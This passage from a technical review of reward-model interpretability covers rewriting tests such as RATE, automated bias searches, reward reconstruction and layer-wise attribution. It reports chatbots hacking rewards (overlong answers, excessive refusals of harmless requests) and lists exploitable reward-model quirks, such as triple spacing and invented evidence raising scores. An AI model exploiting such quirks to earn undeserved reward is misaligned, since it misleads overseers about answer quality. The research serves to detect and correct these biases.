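Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes have the same distribution in both directions, so that it fixes as many typos when it adds an attribute as when it removes one. The second is that these changes add to the reward independently of everything else. We can then write the reward as g(W) + h(ξ), where W is the attribute, ξ stands for whatever the rewriter changes by accident, and g also covers the parts of the response that stay fixed. For a response that has the attribute, the double-rewrite estimate becomes

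[g(1) + h(ξ″)] − [g(0) + h(ξ′)]

with ξ′ from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. Because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, h(ξ″) and h(ξ′) have the same average and cancel, leaving g(1) − g(0).

The second assumption fails if the penalty for typos depends on the attribute. For example, a formal tone might add 1 to the reward of a clean text, while typos subtract 2 from the reward of a formal text and 1 from that of an informal one. Formality would then make no difference in a text full of typos, because the extra penalty cancels the gain. RATE would still estimate an effect of 1, because it compares only texts that GPT-4o has cleaned.

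One of the paper's samples shows how the first assumption can fail. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. GPT-4o changed this to "unable to" to make the sentiment negative, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again raised the reward to 0.109. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore 0.068 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.070. But the negative version is also false, and the second rewrite can't cancel an error that occurs in only one direction, so the double-rewrite estimate still mixes the effect of sentiment with that of accuracy.

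On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' often-reported bias towards long responses may come mainly from faulty comparisons. They also looked at a reward model meant to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model, FsfairX. The improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than with the simple comparison, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

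The paper lists rewards for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter. Averaged over these, the effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a firm estimate, and part of the drop may occur because the second rewrite doesn't always restore the original length. The two rewrites would then differ too little in length, and RATE would underestimate its effect. In one example, GPT-4o expanded a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives and then shortened it, but the shortened version still explains a point that the original only named.

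### Whether people share the preference

A reward model isn't necessarily at fault for rewarding an attribute, because people may like the attribute too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differ in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and compared the majority judgement with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

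The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People liked structure too, so the higher rate isn't evidence of a greater bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, but on more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. Across all five attributes, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

The rewrites still change several things at once. In the paper's example of added length, an answer about exercise goes from mentioning reduced stress to mentioning "notable reductions in cortisol levels", which also adds jargon and detail. Double rewriting doesn't remove these differences if the rewriter adds jargon when it lengthens a text and drops it when it shortens one.

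The training data seems to be part of the cause. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on such data can learn to use these attributes as a shortcut.

### Attributes that nobody listed

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose attributes, so the search isn't limited to a list that people wrote in advance. The language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute, the reward model scores the results, and the most promising attributes are varied and tested again. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward while a separate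 judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the responses without it.

On Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark of reward models at the time, the search found 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a final test on new prompts. One was putting three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by chance, through a sampled response with a typo. Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. Someone writing a list of 15 attributes to test would probably not include extra spacing. Another result came from the search's suggestion about invented evidence. When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time.

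Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies to rewrite responses in the final tests. An effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style, although all three may share some habits, such as correcting grammar. Whether a preference counts as a bias depends heavily on the judge. For example, the confirmed biases include suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

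They also found that averaging over all prompts can hide an effect. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Any report of an attribute's effect therefore needs to describe the prompts used to measure it.

### Training a model to explain rewards

The methods described so far use many rewrites for each explanation and then discard the results. *RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, uses those results to train a language model that explains new pairs of responses directly. Given two responses and which one scored higher, the model writes short descriptions of behaviours that may explain the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it".

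The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's descriptions of 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several descriptions for each of 4,000 further pairs, and a language model tests each description as before, by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. Finally, the explainer trains on preferences between descriptions that passed both tests and descriptions that didn't, much as a chatbot trains on preferences between responses.

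The researchers evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three descriptions per pair. The attribute method in the table comes from Jiang and colleagues, with GPT-4o choosing three attributes for each pair. The last two columns show the explainer with the highest final score for each reward model.

| Reward model | Attribute method | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after feedback |
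|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

When trained only to imitate GPT-4o, the explainer did worse than GPT-4o, so its later gain over GPT-4o came from the feedback. But even the best version's explanations failed at least one of the tests more often than not, so an explanation that a user hasn't tested would probably fail too.

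The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts as a success. If rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, a description would pass each test about half the time and both about a quarter of the time. The attribute method does worse than this, and on FsfairX its success rate for adding the behaviour is only 27.4%. This is probably because many of its descriptions fail before any rewriting. A language model first checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and weaker or absent in the lower-scored one, and a broad attribute such as "clarity" may often fail this check. If so, the method's low figures partly reflect vague descriptions and don't show that the reward model ignores the attributes.

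*RewardExplainer* compares each rewrite with the original response, so RATE's objection to single rewrites applies. Requiring success in both directions gives some protection against this problem. A rewriter that polishes everything will tend to raise the rewards of both rewrites, which makes the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder. The success rates on FsfairX, 65.3% for addition and 58.6% for removal, fit this pattern.

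An explanation can pass both tests and still give a misleading idea of an effect's size. One pair of responses in the paper answers "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed explanation is that the better response answers directly before giving context. The lower-scored response confusingly says that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly" but can't fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. This made the response more direct but also supplied a clear and correct answer. When the rewriter moved the same statement to the end of the explanation in the higher-scored response, the reward fell from 7.1 to 5.8. Since that response was correct in both versions, the drop of 1.3 is probably a better estimate of the effect of directness than the rise of 2.7.

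In the paper, two language models graded the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else, and the averages were between 9.2 and 9.6. One of the graders had also written the rewrites, though the other gave similar marks. High marks don't rule out unintended changes that affect the reward, because a reward model may respond to differences that a grader misses or doesn't penalise. A more direct test would be to rewrite each response again to restore the behaviour, then measure how far the reward is from its original value.

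### Using explanations to correct a reward model

An explanation that identifies a real bias should help to remove it. To find biases, *RewardExplainer* looked for pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people, and kept the descriptions that passed both tests. For RM-Mistral-7B, it grouped these into six behaviours: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of the edits are tiny. The paper illustrates assertive phrasing by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

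They then inserted such behaviours into the rejected responses of existing preference pairs and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other response. This produced between 528 and 811 new pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, and on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

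| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | With targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | With targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
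| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | With targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which uses ordinary pairs alone, accounts for more than half of the improvement in all three reward models. The targeted pairs make a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they add 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B beyond the control. For the Skywork model, which started with the highest scores, they add less than half a point on either test.

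Bharadwaj and colleagues had earlier trained reward models on pairs of responses in which the version with more of a biased attribute was labeled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Most of the disagreement remained, even though the training covered the same five attributes as the test.

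Both kinds of training could also overcorrect. *RewardExplainer* keeps a targeted pair only if the behaviour is present in the rejected response and absent from the preferred one. In those pairs, a response that states its uncertainty precisely is always the rejected one, so the reward model could learn to penalise such statements even where they are accurate and useful. To test for this, one could add the same behaviours to good responses and measure whether the corrected model now lowers their rewards.

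## Searching for the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest

Rewriting tests start from existing answers and change attributes that a person or language model has selected. A search can start with fewer assumptions. Because a reward model outputs a single number, we can score many responses to one prompt, sort them, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The arbitrary offset shared by all of the prompt's scores doesn't affect the order.

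The search is difficult because there are so many possible responses. Llama 3, a family of open language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A computer can score all of the roughly 128,000 one-token responses, but there are more than 16 billion two-token responses.

### Every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four started training from Google's Gemma 2 and six from a version of Llama 3. Two further prompts replaced "greatest" with "best" and "worst".

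Two of the reward models come from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity", and its lowest to slurs and words for rape and murder. The one based on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom", and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code such as ".assertFalse", but also to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's list reflects training for harmlessness and the Llama model's list reflects training for helpfulness. That can't be the whole explanation, because they later noted that both models learned from the same preference data.

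They also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The choices covered more than 7,000 items. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings of these items agreed with one another at 0.55 on average, and with the human ranking at only 0.29. One model ranked "Sports bra" first, while five ranked "Unconditional love" first.

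Some of the largest gaps involved sex and identity groups. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the website's visitors but 6,591st on average among the models. Christian and colleagues think the names of such groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. The ranking can't confirm this, and the question put to the models may also contribute to the gaps. The models scored each item as a chatbot's reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a visitor who ranks an item highly might still find it a strange reply. The visitors also weren't a representative sample of people.

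### Framing and word frequency

Christian and colleagues used dictionaries that rate how positive or negative words are. Under the "greatest" prompt, rewards rose with a word's rating, and in eight of the ten models they rose faster among positive words than among negative ones. Under the "worst" prompt, negative words scored higher, and on average rewards changed faster with the rating among negative words than among positive ones, though only five models showed this. The models seem to distinguish more finely among words that suit the question than among words that don't. If the same holds for full answers, a reward model would be less precise in scoring bad responses than good ones.

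The "worst" ranking also only partly reversed the "best" ranking. Many tokens scored badly under both prompts, while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) scored well under both.

Common words tended to get higher rewards than rare ones, which is odd for models meant to judge quality. The effect was statistically significant in ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English. When Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the count fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", and rose to eight for "worst". The evidence for a frequency bias is therefore fairly strong for "worst" and weak for "best".

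### The influence of the base model

Sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how well two reward models' rankings agreed. But three of the four Gemma models were in the top five of a public leaderboard, while all the Llama models were between 10th and 20th, so the agreement could come from the base model or from whatever made the models good at the benchmark.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this with 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love"). For positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher, though the difference was moderate. The ten highest-scoring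 tokens included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models, so communion words were more common in both.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that the base models themselves give to these words, even before any training on instructions or preferences. To look for it across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token, log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The trouble is that this number can be huge for tokens neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

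score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 has a log difference of 1.4 and a score of 0.35. A junk token with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ has a larger log difference, 6.9, but a score of almost zero. With this measure, "Freedom" ranked first in the comparison of the smallest Gemma model with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

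The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, with the same data and settings but different base models. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest early in training, narrowed for about a third of the run, and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more data shrank it further, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of it. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after training on that many pairs. The experiments show that the base model can affect the reward model's final preferences, though they covered only one pair of values and models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues leave it to methods that examine the network's internals to explain how the preference passes from the base model's weights into the reward.

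### From one token to a full answer

Reward models learn from full answers, often several paragraphs long, so the single token ".assertFalse" is very different from anything in their training. To test longer responses, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm designed to find text that makes chatbots break their rules. It starts from a string of fixed length, such as a row of x's, uses the gradient to propose token swaps, and keeps swaps that move the reward in the desired direction. Unlike the one-token search, this search can miss the true maximum.

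They ran it on one reward model, the 2-billion-parameter one based on Gemma. Many patterns carried over. Strings of code fragments scored lowest, down to about −17, and "Jews" appeared in low-scoring strings for both "greatest" and "worst". For "What is the worst thing ever?", some of the highest scores went to strings saying the matter is debatable. But the winning strings were mostly ungrammatical, and a chatbot would be unlikely to write them.

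One of their results suggests caution about the exact ranking of words. For the "greatest" prompt, "LOVE" scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 between two bold markers. The twenty highest single tokens differ by less than a point, so adding the markers changed the reward several times as much as the choice among those tokens.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally test the framing effect or the comparison with people on longer sequences. The 54 later prompts also ask for only one word. A one-word search can't detect preferences that only appear in longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Length can't vary when every response is one token. One-token rankings are good evidence that reward models differ and that some of the difference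 comes from the base model, but they are weak evidence about how any of these models would rank two essays on freedom and love.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

For full answers, researchers can search over descriptions of responses instead of the responses themselves. The search by Wang and colleagues, which found the preference for extra spaces between words, covers 20 topics, such as medical advice and workplace emails. For each topic, six open language models write the sampled responses. The language model that proposes attributes isn't told that the aim is to find biases, and it is given reversed rewards so that it looks for faults in the responses that actually score highest.

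The search then runs for five rounds of testing and keeps about 16 attributes after each. From the second round on, a language model also writes four variations of each attribute it kept. Five rounds gave better results than testing the same total of 320 candidates in a single round, although each version of the search ran only once.

The rounds matter because the first step can propose only attributes that appear in the samples. Wang and colleagues tested that step by adding an artificial bonus to a reward model's scores for responses with section headers, bulleted lists or openings such as "Sure". The step identified the rewarded attribute most often when some of the samples had it and others didn't. Triple spaces appeared in essentially none of the sampled responses, so the first step alone would probably have missed them.

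The preference for triple spaces also depends strongly on the topic:

| Topic | Change in reward from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The chatbot's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

These figures show that the preference exists on some topics and reverses on others, but not how the reward model computes it. The model might respond to the spacing itself, to the higher token count, or to a resemblance to some kind of text in its training data, and the scores are consistent with all three.

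The choice of rewriting model can affect the result as much as the topic does. Replacing short bullets with long ones in lists of TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 when one language model did the rewriting and by 0.27 when another did. That candidate failed the final test, which required an effect with at least two of the three rewriting models.

The search produced candidates for only 7 of the 20 topics, but this doesn't mean that the reward model is unbiased on the other 13. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for superficial cues that predict the label, had the same limitation on a set of preference pairs. None of its 95 candidate cues was significant for one group of prompts. The paper says this could mean either that the group had no such cues or that the search couldn't express them.

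A real bias can also have no effect on training if the chatbot never writes anything that triggers it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a chatbot to find undeserved high scores itself. Once a search finds a bias, developers can train against it, as *RewardExplainer* does with explanations learned from rewriting tests, or edit it out of the scalar head, as *BiasReducer* (2026) does.

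### Searching for a whole rubric

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched for a complete set of written criteria. Their method, ARGO, trains a language model to write rubrics. A second language model uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses, and the rubric gets a higher reward the closer these judgements are to the reward model's preference probabilities. On new pairs, the best rubrics for one reward model agreed with it about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

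That reward model had learned from ordinary users. Its rubric rewarded concrete results such as code or lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and accepting the user's premise over questioning it. The rubric for a second reward model, trained on the choices of experts in the company's policies, penalised long menus of options and rewarded short refusals. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the two groups saw different prompts and responses.

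A criterion in such a rubric can predict the reward model's choices without causing them, for instance if the model scores longer answers higher and confident answers tend to be longer. Rewriting answers to change one criterion at a time would help check this. Sodhi and colleagues also do not establish whether removing an unwanted criterion from the rubric would improve a chatbot trained with it.

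### Reconstructing a reward from a chatbot's behaviour

Sometimes the reward model isn't available, and researchers have only the chatbot it helped to train. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward by comparing this chatbot with the version from before the training. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained chatbot and four from the earlier version. A new network scores all five, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the network learns to pick out the trained chatbot's response. If that response scores 2 and the other four score 0, it gets a probability of about 0.65. Like training on preference pairs, this method leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt.

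To check the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues applied it to chatbots trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89 (the abstract gives only the highest figure), and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. They also trained new chatbots on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred these to the originals in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

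The next step looks for features behind reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores without giving better answers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation just before the network's scalar head as a sum of a few features. The head is linear, so each feature adds its own amount to the reward. For feature i, the method compares its average contribution on known examples of hacking, H̄_i, with its usual mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i:

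H_i = (H̄_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Suppose a feature for padding usually contributes 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on hacked responses. Its index is 3, above the threshold of 2, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that rises from 1.4 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of only 0.2, so the method does not flag it, even though it contributes more to the reward.

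This procedure flagged 22 features for a chatbot that wrote overlong answers and 19 for one that refused too much. GPT-4o gave them labels such as "verbosity" and "refusal templates". The labels are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4o saw only passages from hacked responses. Passages from overlong answers would probably look wordy whatever the feature represented.

The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses fairly well. A random hacked response had a larger total than a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward. On overlong answers, the features reached 88% and a simple heuristic reached 79%. The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the table of detection results doesn't include precision. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from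 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This suggests that the features capture something that affects the chatbot's behaviour.

IR3 needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering a new one. Its features also come from the reconstruction, a separate network with 98 million parameters. Two networks can rank responses in nearly the same order but compute their scores differently, so finding out how the original reward model computes its scores requires that model's own activations.

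## Projecting internal activations onto the reward direction

A reward model's scalar head is linear, so we can calculate how much each layer's output adds to the reward.

Researchers do something similar with language models. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the result is what the model would predict if no later layer added anything. Direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents alongside the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the output of a single layer or attention head. Both methods return one number for every word in the vocabulary, so the researcher has to choose which words to look at.

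Training a reward model fixes the direction to project onto, so there is no need to choose one. Nadaf's reward-lens library, released in April 2026, replaces the unembedding with this direction, w_r. The same substitution works for a safety classifier with a scalar head.

### The exact sum

Let e be the embedding of the response's last token, and let a_ℓ and m_ℓ be what the attention part and the MLP of layer ℓ write at that token. For a model with L layers, the final vector is

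h = e + Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Multiplying both sides by w_r and adding the bias gives

r = w_r · e + Σ_ℓ (w_r · a_ℓ + w_r · m_ℓ) + b

A model with 32 layers has 65 such terms plus the bias. For a preference pair, we subtract the terms of one response from those of the other. This cancels the bias and the arbitrary offset that both responses share because they have the same prompt. In a single response, a part of the model could have a large term just because it writes this offset.

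The formula leaves out one step. Most models normalise h before the head reads it, usually by dividing it by its root mean square, ρ(h), and multiplying each entry by a learned weight. We can fold the learned weights into w_r, but not ρ, because it depends on the whole vector. The sum remains exact if we divide every term except the bias by the ρ of the complete vector. (Nadaf's formulas omit ρ. But Nadaf also expects the terms and the bias to add up to the model's own reward, which they can do only if the software applies the same scale to every term.)

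Even when the contributions sum exactly to the reward, a part's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that part. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the normalisation divides it by its length, and w_r is (10, 0). An attention part writes (3, 0) and an MLP writes (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), with length 5, so the reward is 10 × 3/5 = 6. The decomposition attributes all 6 points to the attention part and none to the MLP. Without the MLP, the vector would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the reward would be 10. The MLP therefore lowers the reward by 4 even though it writes nothing along w_r. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same effect in language models, where a change in one part's output rescales the contributions of all the others.

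Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in the language model GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They compared each attention head's attribution with the change in the correct word's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the error disappeared. Nobody seems to have measured this on a reward model, but normalisation works the same way there.

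Normalisation also complicates comparisons between two responses. Suppose a part writes 10 along w_r in both, but ρ is 2 for one response and 2.5 for the other. Dividing by ρ gives terms of 5 and 4, so the part seems to explain one point of the reward difference even though it wrote the same amount along w_r both times.

### Following the reward through the layers

The counterpart of the logit lens projects the residual stream after each layer, h_ℓ, onto the reward direction:

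r_ℓ = w_r · h_ℓ + b

For a preference pair, Nadaf plots the difference between the two responses' projections at each layer and records the depth at which this difference first reaches half its final value. Training fitted w_r only to vectors from the last layer, so r_ℓ is not a calibrated reward at earlier layers.

Normalisation is part of the problem. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation before the unembedding, as *MicroLens* (2026) notes, but Nadaf's version omits it at intermediate layers. If the attention part comes before the MLP in the toy model, the normalised projection falls from 10 after the attention part to 6 after the MLP, while the unnormalised projection stays at 30, which hides the MLP's effect. Nadaf reports that the depths given below hardly depend on whether normalisation is applied.

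A more serious problem is that a model may represent a preference in early layers along a different direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each layer to read a language model's preferences. The probe at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6, but the probes' directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26 onwards. Projecting early layers onto the late direction would have missed much of what the early probes could read. So when half the reward difference appears late, the model may have formed the preference late, or it may have formed it earlier and only later rotated it into line with w_r.

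Later layers can also change what an earlier part of the model wrote. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later attention heads can amplify or cancel a contribution, and that an MLP can turn an output with no component along the relevant direction into one that has such a component. According to the paper, a learned linear map could in principle correct for the effects of the attention heads but not those of the MLPs.

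Two such maps exist for language models. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the final vector. For a reward model, only the map's product with w_r matters, so each layer needs one vector instead of a large matrix. For the Jacobian lens, that vector is essentially the average gradient of the reward with respect to the layer's residual stream.

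### Results on two reward models

Nadaf applied both projections to two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The data were about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the depth at which half the final difference appears, as a fraction of the network, with the standard deviation across pairs. It also gives the average size of the final difference.

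| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the difference typically doesn't reach half its final size until the last three or four layers. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output. In ArmoRM, the difference reaches that point earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's more complicated head.

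The ArmoRM figures may reflect how depth is measured. Its depths always rise with the size of the final difference, from 0.64 for a difference of 0.02 to 0.78 for a difference of 0.10. The measure records the first time the difference reaches half its final value, so if the final difference is tiny, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to reach that threshold. Leaving out the pairs with the smallest differences would show how much of the pattern remains.

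The decomposition by parts also shows large contributions near the end of the network. Nadaf ranked the parts for each pair by the size of their contribution. For both models, the last MLP was in the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. A random ranking would put it there in about 31. In Skywork, the two MLPs before it appeared nearly as often. ArmoRM's lists were more mixed, and the MLP in the thirteenth layer made the top ten in 139 of the 200 safety pairs.

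The last MLP writes to the residual stream just before the head reads it, and its output can depend on everything the earlier layers have computed. A large term for this MLP shows that it writes much of the reward, but the computation that determines the reward may have happened much earlier. Nadaf recommends using the projections only for exploration, because the library's own patching experiment ranked the components quite differently.

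For the same reason, it's hard to say much about shared mechanisms. Skywork's lists of most frequent parts for the four kinds of pair overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM. This could mean that Skywork uses the same mechanisms to judge safety and correctness, or only that different judgements pass through the same last few layers.

### Why ArmoRM has no single reward direction

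Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM to make rewards easier to interpret. Its head has one weight vector for each of 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted these vectors to human and machine ratings while keeping the network below the head frozen. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and gives each objective a nonnegative weight, and these weights add up to one.

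Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple λ_i of the verbosity score from each. Wang and colleagues chose λ_i to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. If g_i(x) is the gate's weight for objective i on prompt x, the direction that ArmoRM uses for that prompt is

w(x) = Σ_i g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_verbosity)

The reward direction is fixed for any one prompt but changes from prompt to prompt. For example, a response might score 1 point higher than its rival on helpfulness and 2 points lower on safety. If the weights are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety on a mathematics prompt, its overall reward is 0.7 higher than its rival's. If they are 0.2 and 0.8 on a prompt about weapons, its reward is 1.4 lower.

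For ArmoRM, the library defaults to the plain average of the 19 vectors, which omits both the gate and the verbosity correction. In the example, equal weights would put the response 0.5 behind on both prompts, when it should be ahead on the mathematics prompt. Nadaf offers the average as an approximation for aggregate analyses and warns against treating any single direction as ArmoRM's own. But because the gate depends only on the prompt, one could compute w(x) for each prompt and use it for both responses. The decomposition would then be as exact as Skywork's, and repeating the depth measurement with it would show whether the early ArmoRM figures come from the model or from the averaging.

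### Concept vectors and their straight lines

The library can also project a concept onto the reward direction. It takes pairs of responses in which only one shows the concept, subtracts their activations, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. The cosine between this vector v and w_r is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nadaf then added αv to the residual stream for six values of α between −2 and 2, recorded the reward, and fitted the slope of reward against α. The ratios below are the slope divided by the cosine.

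| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Slope | Ratio | ArmoRM: cosine | Slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
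| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

On Skywork, the reward rose in almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf considers this strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, at least locally.

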